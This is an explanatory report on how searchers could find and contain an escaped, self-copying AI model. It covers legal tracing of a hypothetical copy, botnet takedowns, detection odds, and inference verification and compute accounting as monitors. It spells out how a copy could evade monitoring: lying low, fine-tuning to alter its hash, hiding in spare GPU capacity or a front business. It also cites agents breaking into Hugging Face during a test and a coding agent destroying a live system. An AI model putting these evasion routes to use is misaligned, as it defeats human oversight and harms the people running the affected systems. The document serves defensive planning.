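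The other type is a hunter/killer AI, which would spread to the machines where the rogue AI was running and remove it. It would have to break into those machines, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, because the restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also make it too weak to win. But the hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into.

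For a single escaped copy on eight GPUs, either tool would be far out of proportion. A hunter would have to break into huge numbers of innocent people's computers to look for the copy, which is illegal in most countries. It would also make the search harder for everyone else, because every copy of the hunter could set off a false alarm. Other searchers would be looking for an unknown AI that breaks into servers, installs itself and uses their chips, and the hunter would do the same.

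Something similar happened on a small scale in 2003, when somebody released a worm called Welchia that spread to Windows computers, removed another worm called Blaster, and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw both worms used. Welchia produced so much traffic while scanning for new machines that it disrupted networks.

The hunter also has to recognise its target on each machine it reaches, and Vermeer's paper doesn't offer a way to do that. If someone found a reliable way, cloud companies could run the check on their own machines, without a program that breaks in. Those checks would miss any server whose owner wasn't taking part, including the neglected ones that an escaped AI would find easiest to take over.

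## How does a suspicious signal become a confirmed location?

When a victim or a monitoring system detects suspicious activity, investigators have to trace the activity to a particular machine and get permission to search it. Several organisations hold the records they need, and many can't or won't hand them over without a legal order.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a small engineering firm in Ohio notices that someone has been logging in to its file server with a stolen password. The intruder is an escaped AI running on eight rented GPUs in Virginia. Its traffic passes through a relay, a rented server in the Netherlands, so the firm sees only a Dutch IP address. The firm calls the FBI without knowing that the intruder is an AI or that it is running in Virginia.

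| Record | Who holds it | What releases it to the FBI | Usual time | Where the trail can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login log showing an IP address | The firm | The firm's consent | Hours, once the firm notices | The server has already overwritten the log |
| Owner of that address | Public internet registers | Nothing, because anyone can look | Minutes | The address belongs to another victim's hijacked machine |
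| Customer record for the relay | Dutch hosting company | A request to the Dutch authorities | Months | The company kept no logs, or its country won't help |
| Payments for the relay | Public blockchain | Nothing | Hours to days | A service has mixed many people's money |
| Customer record for the GPUs | Rental company in Virginia | A subpoena | Days to weeks | The customer is a reseller that kept no records |
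| Contents of the machine | Rental company or data centre | A search warrant | A day or two, once the evidence is ready | The customer has left and the company has wiped the disk |

The times are rough estimates based on ordinary cybercrime cases.

The firm might never have called. A US rule will require many companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. It generally exempts small businesses and covers only substantial incidents, so it probably wouldn't apply to this firm. It might not apply to a large company either, if a copy was only using some idle GPUs. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* reported that the White House was still reviewing the rule on 11 November. Until it takes effect, the US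 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can only encourage most organisations to report. CISA's new reporting form describes attackers' methods in standard terms, which could help the agency notice that two victims had the same intruder.

The FBI quickly learns which Dutch company owns the address, but only the company knows which customer was using it on the night of the break-in. Hosting companies routinely delete their logs, so the FBI first asks for them to be preserved. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with 24-hour contact points. The Dutch authorities can order the company to keep the records for at least 60 days while the formal request goes through.

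The formal request takes the longest. In 2013, a panel appointed by President Obama found that the US took about 10 months on average to answer such requests from other countries. Suppose the Dutch take three months. A German prosecutor would have got the same records much faster, because EU rules that have applied since August 2026 let prosecutors order a hosting company in another member state to produce data within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency.

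The name on the Dutch account is false, but the record shows that the customer controlled the relay from an address in Virginia and paid from a cryptocurrency wallet. The public ledger shows the same wallet paying a Virginia GPU rental company $17,500 a month, so the login address and the payments both point to that company.

The FBI can get basic customer details from that company with a subpoena, a written demand that doesn't need a judge's approval for this kind of record. To search the machine, it must convince a judge that the machine probably holds evidence of a crime, in this case the break-in in Ohio. If the copy had earned its money legally and broken into nothing, the FBI would have much less to show a judge. Lawmakers wrote computer crime laws with human offenders in mind, so it is unclear whether an AI that copies itself without anyone's help has committed an offence.

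The rental company can then identify the rack and the server. Investigators should copy the machine's memory before anyone unplugs it, because the memory may contain the key to an encrypted disk and is lost when the power goes off. To confirm that the weight file is a copy of the developer's model, they can run it through a hash function, a calculation that reduces a file of any size to a short string of characters. If the developer gets the same string from its original, the files are identical, and the developer hasn't had to show anyone its weights. If the copy has been trained further, the strings will differ, and experts would have to compare the numbers in the two files directly.

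In this example the search takes about four months, most of it spent waiting for the Dutch records. In Palisade's experiments, a new copy took at most an hour to set up, so the FBI could easily arrive at a machine that the AI had left months earlier. It would then have to look for a record of where the weights went next. US companies may hand over records without an order if they believe somebody's life is in danger, which can cut the wait from weeks to hours, but a stolen password at an engineering firm would be unlikely to qualify.

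### Finding one copy and finding them all

Suppose there are 10 copies, and each has a 1% chance a day of being found, independently of the others. The chance that a particular copy is still hidden after 100 days is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that all 10 are still hidden is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the searchers have almost certainly found at least one. But the chance that they have found all 10 is 0.63^10, or about 1%.

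| Days | Chance of having found at least one | Average number found | Chance of having found all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 1.0 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 30 | 95% | 2.6 | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 100 | More than 99.99% | 6.3 | 1% |
| 365 | Almost 100% | 9.7 | 77% |

This assumes that the copies don't make more copies. At the start, the searchers find one copy every ten days on average, so the ten copies would only need to make one more every ten days to keep their number steady.

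The copies' chances of being found are also unlikely to be independent, because a seized machine might contain passwords, a wallet, notes, or a log of where it sent the weights. If each of the other nine copies has a 50% chance of appearing in these records, the searchers will find four or five more on average, but have only a 1 in 512 chance of finding all nine. A shared account, like the outside storage account that the OpenAI agents used, would be much better evidence, because it could lead to all of them.

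A seizure could also warn the other copies. If they regularly exchange messages, they will notice that one has gone silent. Suppose this makes them more careful, and the daily chance of finding each one falls from 1% to 0.1%. The searchers would then need about seven years to have an even chance of finding all nine remaining copies, instead of less than nine months.

The searchers may therefore want to leave the first copy running for a while and watch which machines it contacts. This is a reasonable risk if the copy is writing product descriptions, but much less so if it is attacking a hospital.

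### What happened to two large botnets

Police and security companies have tried before to remove every copy of a program. Like Torpig, the Conficker worm got its instructions through a changing list of domain names. A group of companies, researchers and internet authorities registered or blocked those names before the worm's operators could use them. When a later version began generating 50,000 names a day, the group needed help from domain registries in more than 100 countries.

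The defenders largely stopped the criminals from controlling the infected computers, but the worm stayed on them. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. Estimates of the number of infected machines in early 2009 ranged from a few million to 15 million, even though the machines were contacting servers that the defenders controlled. An escaped AI has no reason to contact such a server, so searchers might not know even roughly how many copies there were.

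Emotet, a botnet that spread mainly by email, shows the value of acting everywhere at once. According to US prosecutors, it infected more than 1.6 million computers in less than ten months. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of several hundred of its servers in a coordinated operation, so that infected computers began contacting the police instead of the criminals. German police, who had been investigating since 2018, then used Emotet's own update system to send out a file that uninstalled it in April.

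Criminals had rebuilt Emotet by November 2021 using computers infected with another program. An escaped AI could similarly recover from one overlooked weight file.

The AI might also be harder to disable than a botnet, since its copies may not depend on a central server. But if it ran on only ten GPU servers, police could visit every one, which they can't do with a botnet of 1.6 million computers. If they knew where all ten servers were, they could remove them in the same hour, since police forces have already managed harder operations.

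### When governments don't know who is attacking

Officials may have to respond long before anyone finds a machine running the AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

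One of the participants' main needs was attribution, or working out who was responsible, because the best response to a Chinese attack was incompatible with the best response to a rogue AI. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to head off Chinese action around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. They also recognised that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the AI was doing.

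Participants identified some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs, they wanted the government to invest in identifying AI-enabled attackers more quickly.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of whether they could find it out. The organisers told the participants the answer after a fictional week, whereas the investigation of the Hugging Face attack took nine days using the developer's own logs. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places. Still, the invented Ohio case illustrates a realistic problem. If the relay had been in China, the first address would have pointed there, and officials in a hurry might have stopped looking.

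Investigators who find the right machine may still not know what happened. Bollinger and colleagues note that investigators of ordinary cyberattacks ask who was responsible, but here they must also ask what they are looking at. It could be an AI acting on its own, an AI under a criminal's control, or a company's agent working normally in unusual conditions.

### Proposals for pooling evidence

The investigation in the invented case was slow partly because each organisation had only one piece of the evidence. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose two remedies, the simpler of which is a standard for public security alerts about AI agents. They complain that AI companies often publish alerts late, name a product without the exact model version, and claim that some share of an attack was automated without defining their terms. Under the standard, an alert would name the model and version and describe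 how the agents were organised and which tools they used.

The standard would give low priority to IP addresses because an attacker can easily change them. That makes sense for recognising the next attack, but searchers need those addresses to locate a machine. An alert could also tip off the AI, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that agents may read the alerts and adapt.

Their second proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, an international body where AI developers and cloud companies would share signs of malicious agents, possibly in near real time. They point to two working models. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight scams, has grown from 40 million shared signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of what it shares is new to the organisation receiving it. In CRISP, an American scheme covering about 70% of the North American electricity market,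 electricity companies install a device that automatically sends records of their network activity to a central team.

In the Virginia case, if the FBI had posted the wallet address to an exchange like this, the rental company could have checked its customers that afternoon. Mittelsteadt and colleagues admit that attackers running openly released models on their own hardware would remain hard to detect, and the same would be true of an escaped copy on private hardware.

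The Arcadia study proposes a different kind of body, an international monitor independent of AI companies and of any single government. Universities, charities, governments and individual analysts would contribute publicly available evidence, and government AI safety institutes would help the monitor access some private data. Bollinger and colleagues suggest funding it with about $50 million over the first two to three years, mostly from philanthropists.

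They acknowledge that the monitor would have no power to demand cloud logs or billing records, and that it could become a target for hackers and perhaps for a rogue AI. It might notice a suspicious pattern, but it would still need the police to get records from the Dutch hosting company. The monitor's independence from the companies is valuable for judging their safety claims, but the exchange looks more useful for locating a copy because its members would already hold the customer records.

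As of December 2026, none of the three proposals appears to be in operation. The closest American equivalent is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it collects and checks reports of software flaws that AI models find, and helps get the flaws fixed. That may leave an escaped AI with fewer ways into other people's servers, but Gold Eagle doesn't collect signs that an AI has escaped.

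Other official efforts are at an early stage. On 12 November, a US task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). A month earlier, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project, which is odd because CISA is the agency that collects incident reports.

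The legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. A 2015 law protects US companies from some lawsuits when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats, but Congress had extended it only to 11 December 2026. The House voted to renew it until 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, had insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October. If the law lapsed, companies could still share information, but their lawyers would probably want to review it first.

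### The case against watching everyone

Any system that looks for a few escaped AIs among millions of customers will mostly examine innocent people. Their cloud records can reveal unreleased products, medical research or a journalist's sources, and records of their conversations with AI models can be even more personal. Some people, such as dissidents who could go to prison for what they publish, also have good reasons to rent a server anonymously.

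Governments might also keep a database built to find AIs and use it to find tax evaders, illegal immigrants or political opponents. A future government might not feel bound by the original purpose. Mittelsteadt and colleagues themselves warn that methods for identifying attackers from the way they write prompts could be used to unmask ordinary users. In two runs of the RAND exercise, participants raised civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in large numbers of products.

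Wide monitoring may not work. In 2014, a US oversight board examined a programme that had collected Americans' phone records in bulk. It found no terrorist threat to the country in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Escaped AIs are presumably even rarer than terrorists.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that an escaped AI could do far more damage than most criminals, and that searchers can look for it while protecting privacy. Each company could search its own records and report only the matches, so nobody would need to build a central database. For example, a cloud company could look for a transfer of the missing weights without telling anyone about its other customers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend research into the minimum data companies would need to share. The 2015 law already requires companies to remove personal information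 that isn't directly related to a threat before sharing anything.

Another compromise is that companies could keep the relevant logs for a year after a suspected escape, but police would still need a legal order to read them. This would address one of the weakest points in the invented case, the deletion of logs. The requirement would have to be limited, though. The EU's highest court has repeatedly ruled against laws that make companies keep everyone's communications data in case it is needed later, although it allows some exceptions, including for IP addresses.

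Targeted searches that begin with a stolen weight file, a victim or a wallet seem easy to justify, especially if a judge has to approve the intrusive steps. Constant monitoring of everyone is much harder to defend as long as the detectors would produce thousands of false alarms for each real case. But a targeted search needs a lead, and a copy that does nothing to attract attention may never provide one.

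## Can an AI that lies low be found?

Most ways of finding an escaped AI depend on it doing something people can notice, such as breaking into a server or running up a bill. An AI that wanted to stay hidden could do fewer of these things, but each way of lying low still leaves something for searchers to find.

### Stored, occasional and steady copies

The least noticeable copy is a weight file that is stored on a disk and never run. A copy could also run occasionally, say for an hour a week, or run all the time while avoiding anything that would draw complaints. The table compares these three cases for the eight-GPU model, using the earlier price of $3 per GPU per hour, typical cloud storage prices, and an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second.

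| Copy | Cost per month | Output per week | What searchers could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | $1 to $25 | None | The file, the storage account, records of the original transfer |
| Runs an hour a week | About $105, plus storage | 180,000 tokens | The same, plus short GPU sessions that each begin by loading a terabyte of weights |
| Runs all the time | $17,500 | 30 million tokens | The same, plus GPUs that are always full, regular payments and daily traffic |

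A stored file draws no GPU power and sends no traffic, so searchers have to look for the file itself or for a record of its transfer. A cloud company could hash its customers' large files and compare the hashes with the missing model's hash. Companies already use a similar method to find known images of child abuse.

But any further training changes the file's hash, and *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) suggests that an AI might fine-tune itself slightly to change it. Encrypting the file would also defeat the check, and cloud companies can't scan drives that people keep at home. The search would be cheap enough to be worth doing, but finding nothing would be only weak evidence that no copy exists.

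A stored file can't start itself. Something has to obtain a suitable machine, load the weights and give the model its first instruction. That could be a person, another running copy, or a small program set to act on a certain date or after a certain event. Such a program needs very little computing power, but it has to run somewhere, and it needs a working way to get GPUs. Passwords expire and companies close unused accounts, so a restart is less likely to work the longer the file is stored. A file with nothing to start it is very hard to find, but it is harmless unless somebody finds it and runs it.

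A check at a random moment would have only a 1 in 168 chance of catching the hour-a-week copy running. The cloud company would still have a billing record of every session, so an investigator who already suspected the account could easily find the sessions. But a customer who spends $105 a month on GPUs is unlikely to attract suspicion.

The copy that runs all the time leaves far more evidence, but all of it could look like the records of an ordinary small business. Bollinger and colleagues write that a capable agent "needs only to look normal".

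### How quiet changes the odds

A quieter copy is less likely to be discovered on any given day. If the daily chance of discovery falls from 1% to 0.01%, the copy's chance of still being hidden after 100 days rises from 37% to 99%.

| Daily chance of discovery | Still hidden after 100 days | After a year | After five years | Even chance of discovery by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 3% | Almost 0% | 69 days |
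| 0.1% | 90% | 69% | 16% | 1.9 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 96% | 83% | 19 years |

Nobody has measured these chances for an AI. The table also treats every day as equally risky, but a quiet copy is probably easiest to find when it first transfers its weights, and the records of that transfer don't last. If a company keeps its logs for 90 days, a copy with a 1% daily chance of discovery has a 40% chance of still being undiscovered when the record of its transfer is deleted. At 0.1% a day, the chance is 91%.

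### How long human intruders stay hidden

Human intruders provide the best real data on hiding in other people's computers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that the security company Mandiant carried out in 2025. The median dwell time, which is the time from break-in to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 14 days would mean a daily chance of about 5%, and a median of 122 days about 0.6%.

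Criminals often don't need to hide for long. A ransomware gang, for example, has to announce itself to get paid. Spies benefit from staying hidden, so they are a better comparison for an AI that lies low. The North Korean workers, who typically lasted four months, may be the closest comparison for a copy that earns money to rent computers, because they went to work every day.

Some intruders go undetected for much longer. Kutscher reports dwell times of nearly 400 days for a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, which hackers install on network equipment that usually can't run security software. Mandiant (2026) links the rise in the overall median dwell time to intruders who hide on devices like these. A large model couldn't run on a router, but an escaped copy could look for GPU servers that are just as poorly monitored.

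The hacking group Volt Typhoon, which the US government says works for the Chinese state, has stayed hidden in some victims' networks for years. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory written with several other agencies, reports that the group had kept its access for at least five years. An intruder with a 0.6% daily chance of discovery would have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of lasting that long, so Volt Typhoon must have been much harder to find than that in at least some of those networks.

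The agencies believe the group was preparing to sabotage power, water, transport and communications in a future crisis, so it had little to do in the meantime. Once it had legitimate accounts, it did almost nothing except learn about the network. It mostly used software already on the machines, deleted some logs, and may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours.

Even so, Volt Typhoon couldn't stop all activity. Passwords change, so it kept coming back for new ones. In one case it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. In another, a private company saw it stealing passwords at regular intervals. An escaped AI that wanted to keep its access to other people's machines would have to do similar maintenance, which would give searchers an occasional chance to notice it.

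Private companies identified the campaign, according to the first joint warning, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in May 2023 as *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land to Evade Detection*. Over the next nine months, US agencies investigated more victims and found the campaign was wider than they had known. The public report of five-year footholds came at the end of that period, when investigators already knew which habits to look for. If searchers found one quiet copy of an AI, a description of its behavior could likewise help them find others.

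### The intruders nobody found

All of these figures leave out the intruders who are still hidden. Suppose 100 intruders break in on 1 January. Fifty are careless, with a 5% daily chance of discovery, and fifty are quiet, with a 0.01% chance. By the end of the year, investigators will have found all the careless ones and about two of the quiet ones. The median dwell time of the intruders they found will be 14 days, the same as Mandiant's real figure, even though 48 of the 100 are still hidden. So a median of 14 days is possible whether there are no hidden intruders or many.

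The dwell times recorded for intruders who do get caught can also be shorter than the real ones. Investigators date a break-in from the earliest trace they can find, and Kutscher warns that the usual 90 days of logs often don't go back to the start of the break-in. He recommends keeping logs for much longer.

On the other hand, human intruders need less from their victims than an AI copy does. Volt Typhoon needed only access to the networks it broke into. A copy running on a hijacked server also uses the server's GPUs, so it is probably easier to notice than a spy with a stolen password. Dwell times are a much weaker guide to how long a copy could hide on rented GPUs, because the cloud company has no break-in to discover.

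### What lying low costs the AI

An AI that stays quiet gives up most of what it could otherwise do. The copy that runs for an hour a week produces about 180,000 tokens a week, whereas Bollinger and colleagues' very active agent produces 35 million. A copy that is stored without running earns no money and learns nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an active copy has a 1% chance each day of being discovered and a 2% chance of getting enough money to set up another copy, which then does the same. After a year there will be about 38 copies on average. But there is a 50% chance that the searchers eventually find every copy, because in a simple model like this the chance of dying out is the discovery rate divided by the copying rate. If a single copy only hides and its daily chance of discovery is 0.01%, it has a 96% chance of surviving the year, but it makes no new copies.

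Growth also makes the AI easier to find. Thirty-eight copies would need 304 GPUs, which would cost about $665,000 a month to rent. A reader who disagreed with Segerie's post argued that escaped AIs spending a lot of money would have to fool the police and everyone else. He thought they would be stuck on the fringes of society, evading people who wanted to shut them down while trying to keep up with AI companies that had far more computing power.

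A copy in hiding would fall behind newer models, which defenders would be using. Bollinger and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, after an AI had hidden for two years, new models could handle tasks about 11 times as long. The AI Security Institute's estimate of May 2026 puts the doubling time at only about four months, which would make those tasks more than 50 times as long.

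An outdated AI would also struggle to pay for its computing power. Another reader of Segerie's post argued that an escaped AI can support itself only if customers pay more for its work than its computing costs, and that competition from companies running AI agents legally will eliminate that profit. This seems right for honest work. It doesn't apply to an AI that steals its computing power, but stealing would make it harder to stay hidden.

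The copy may also be lost by accident. If a server's owner has a 20% chance each year of replacing it or wiping its disk, a file on that server has about a one in three chance of lasting five years. Spare copies on other servers would help, but each one requires another large transfer and gives searchers another file to find.

### Why it might wait anyway

These costs matter most to an AI that is trying to grow now. Volt Typhoon stayed inactive for years because its access would be most valuable in a crisis, and an escaped AI might wait until people were distracted or relied more heavily on AI systems. One month's rent for eight GPUs would pay for more than 50 years of storage. Segerie argues that an AI could hibernate on ordinary people's computers and would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

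Waiting may also help the AI, because GPUs should get cheaper and more common. A model that needs a rack-mounted server today might run on much less conspicuous hardware in a few years. Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder once self-replication works on cheap, widely available hardware. They are thinking of smaller models that can copy themselves, but better hardware would help an old, large model in the same way.

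It is less clear that a hidden AI could catch up with newer models. One of Segerie's readers suggested that a good enough hacker could steal the leading companies' progress, but breaking into some of the best-defended companies in the world would risk exposing the AI. Downloading a new openly released model would be much safer. The escaped AI would then have to rely on a different model to continue its plans, and that model might have other aims or refuse.

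An AI would also need a reason to wait that long. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test they were taking at the time, so hiding for years would have been useless to them. A copy that escaped to avoid being shut down or retrained would have more reason to wait. None of the known incidents involved an AI that lay low for months, but people would be least likely to discover such cases.

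### Is it a success if the AI stays quiet?

If the risk of discovery keeps an escaped AI from doing much, searching is useful even if it never finds the AI. In the growth example, if searchers can raise a busy copy's daily chance of discovery above 2%, they will find copies faster than the AI makes new ones, and the population will eventually die out. An AI could avoid this by not trying to grow, in which case the searchers would have contained it without getting rid of it. With a 0.01% daily chance of discovery, a copy would last 27 years on average and need to replace itself only once in that time.

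How good that outcome is depends mainly on how long the AI would have to be active before it could do serious harm. Gathering money, computing power and influence would probably take months of visible work, and an AI that can safely run for only an hour a week may never manage it. But if the AI could do the damage within a day of becoming active, lying low would only postpone the harm. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours, and the median intruder in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for two weeks.

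Containment also works only while the monitoring continues. A government or company could easily cut the budget after five years without an incident, and a patient AI might be waiting for that. In the meantime, defenders would have to fix the weaknesses the AI could exploit and keep the records that might show it had restarted.

Searchers would find it hard to tell whether they were succeeding. If they found fewer copies each year, there might be fewer left, or the remaining ones might be better hidden. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which evade detection better will naturally replace the others. Segerie makes a similar argument, and cites a simulation in which digital organisms evolved to avoid elimination by playing dead.

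The evolutionary argument seems weak for a large model in the near term. Digital organisms can go through thousands of generations in a short time, whereas an AI that needs eight GPUs per copy might make only a few copies a year, and exact copies of a weight file offer little variation for selection to act on. Searchers would still tend to find the copies with worse hiding places or riskier behavior first, so the copies left after a few years would be the hardest to find, even if none of them had evolved.

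A developer that knows its model has escaped can at least prepare for its return while it lies low. It can share the model file's hash with cloud companies, replace any passwords the model might have taken, and preserve the logs from around the time of the escape. If nobody knows about the escape, the quiet period doesn't help defenders in this way, because they have no reason to prepare.

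## Can an AI hidden inside legitimate workloads be found?

An escaped copy that limits its activity to avoid detection loses most of its output. It might instead work at full speed somewhere that heavy AI use is normal, such as a cloud account that openly runs a language model, the spare capacity of a company's own AI service, or a business with human staff.

### Three places to hide

An escaped copy could rent eight GPUs from a cloud provider, pay on time and truthfully say that it runs a language model. Full GPU memory, an inference program, a terabyte download and activity at 3 a.m. are all normal for such a customer, and workload classification would only confirm what the customer said.

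The AI still had to copy its weights to the rented machine, so searchers can look for a record of the transfer, and the weights file is still on the disk. The direction of the traffic may help a little, because a company that sells a model's answers receives requests from its users, while a copy working for itself mostly sends them. But a company running its own research agents would also mostly send requests.

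Suppose an insurer runs a customer service chatbot on its own 100 servers. It bought enough GPUs for the busiest afternoon, so many of them are mostly idle at night. A copy of the AI that hijacked this spare capacity wouldn't need an account or any money, and the insurer wouldn't get an unexpected bill.

The insurer could compare the number of answers its chatbot gave with how hard the GPUs had worked. It could also watch the servers' connections, which is probably the better method. A simple chatbot has little reason to contact the wider internet, so a hidden copy that did anything there would need connections the chatbot wouldn't normally make. This method works less well if the chatbot can search the web.

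The third hiding place is a real business. For example, an escaped AI could pose as the remote technical director of a small translation agency, advise the founder to buy sixteen GPUs, and run on them. The agency has real employees, customers and a tax record, so it passes identity and payment checks. If somebody asks for a video call, an employee can join. The GPUs and the electricity bill also make sense for a company that translates with AI.

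The employees are the main remaining source of evidence. Police can question whoever installed the machines and whoever takes instructions from the director. But Bollinger and colleagues warn that people check an AI's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon coding agent, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An outage is easy to notice, but staff would have much less reason to investigate an AI that translated well by day and used the GPUs for itself at night.

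Bollinger and colleagues suggest comparing what an AI tells its operators with what it does, a check they rate as high in value and medium in feasibility. Someone at the agency could check the GPU hours the AI reports against the electricity meter.

### Rerunning a sample of the answers

In all three places the activity looks normal from the outside, so searchers have to check the work itself. One way is inference verification, in which an auditor regenerates some of a model's answers to check whether the declared model produced them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could do this.

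The company logs every prompt and answer, along with the exact model version and the seed, a number that determines the software's random choices between likely words. A separate server reruns randomly chosen log entries on a trusted copy of the model. If the results differ more than they should, the security team investigates.

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with either. GPUs round their intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on factors such as how many other requests the GPU is handling. Occasionally this changes a word, and then everything after it can change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choices switched off, and gave 80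 different answers.

The auditor can avoid most of this problem by giving the trusted model the original answer, rather than having it write a new one, and checking which token it would have chosen at each position with the same seed. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched. A model can check all the positions at once, which is typically 3–5 times faster than writing the answer, so checking 1% of a service's answers would add well under 1% to its computing.

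Karvonen and colleagues could tell a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly after 300 tokens, which is a few paragraphs. A different model should be even easier to spot. Detection was harder when the auditor and the company used different types of GPU. In that case, a small change to one model's randomness setting was difficult to distinguish from normal variation.

Rinberg and colleagues developed their method for a different threat, an intruder who controls the server and hides the model's weights in the wording of its answers. They estimate that verification would slow such a leak by a factor of more than 200, so leaking a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

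Deciding when to raise an alarm is harder. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the scores of many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that 41–87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatched token. When the researchers raised an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classed as dangerous, nearly every series of 250 honest answers set it off, but the simpler of their two simulated leaks never did.

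Their own test adds up weak evidence across many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as honest traffic stays like the traffic they calibrated it on. It detected the simpler leak after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, but on one model it missed the more careful leak at every speed they tried. At the fastest of those speeds, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second would need more than 800 years to do that, but a thousand such servers would need about ten months.

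### How many answers does an auditor need to check?

Suppose 1% of the answers in a log are undeclared, meaning that something other than the declared model produced them. If the auditor checks 300 answers at random, the chance of missing every undeclared one is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This is true whether the log contains a million answers or a billion.

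For the same confidence, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 answers if 0.1% were undeclared, and about 30,000 if 0.01% were. These numbers hold only if rerunning an undeclared answer always reveals it, and if nobody can predict which answers the auditor will choose. If reruns revealed only half of the undeclared answers, the auditor would need to check twice as many answers in total.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor sees every output, so the method fails if a copy uses the insurer's spare capacity. The copy sends its output to its own harness, possibly on the same machine, rather than to the insurer's customers, so the output never enters the log. The undeclared share of the log is then zero, and an auditor could rerun every entry without finding anything.

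Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a complete, tamper-evident log of everything the model sends out. Real logs may have gaps, as OpenAI's did in July.

A copy that rents GPUs could pass inference verification by declaring its real weights and calling them "our in-house model", since every rerun would match. Verification can only show that a declaration is false, so somebody would still have to compare the declared weights with those of the missing model.

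### Accounting for every GPU hour

Unlogged work still uses a GPU, so compute accounting starts from the total work the GPUs could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a company could prove that it hadn't done a forbidden training run. The company would produce a verified receipt for each piece of work, without revealing the details, and show that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips could help by metering their own activity, for example by counting clock cycles.

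The insurer's 100 servers provide 2,400 server-hours a day. A copy that used the equivalent of one server around the clock would take 24 server-hours, or 1%, so the accounts would have to be accurate to better than 1% to reveal it. Honest accounts can be much less accurate than that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a company might declare 10^25 operations when its chips had done 1.5 × 10^25.

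Inference might be easier to account for, but even an error of only 5% would keep an auditor from reliably noticing eight missing GPUs in a cluster of more than 160. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this accounting designed to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for months, far more than one copy needs.

Idle time might be easier to check. A GPU that is running a model draws current very differently from one that is idle, so a power sensor could show whether the insurer's "idle" GPUs really were idle. To stay hidden, the copy would then have to run while the GPUs were also serving customers. Kimpson tested something similar by running training alongside declared inference, in the capacity it left spare, and his detector flagged every five-second stretch that contained training. Nobody seems to have published the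 same test with hidden inference.

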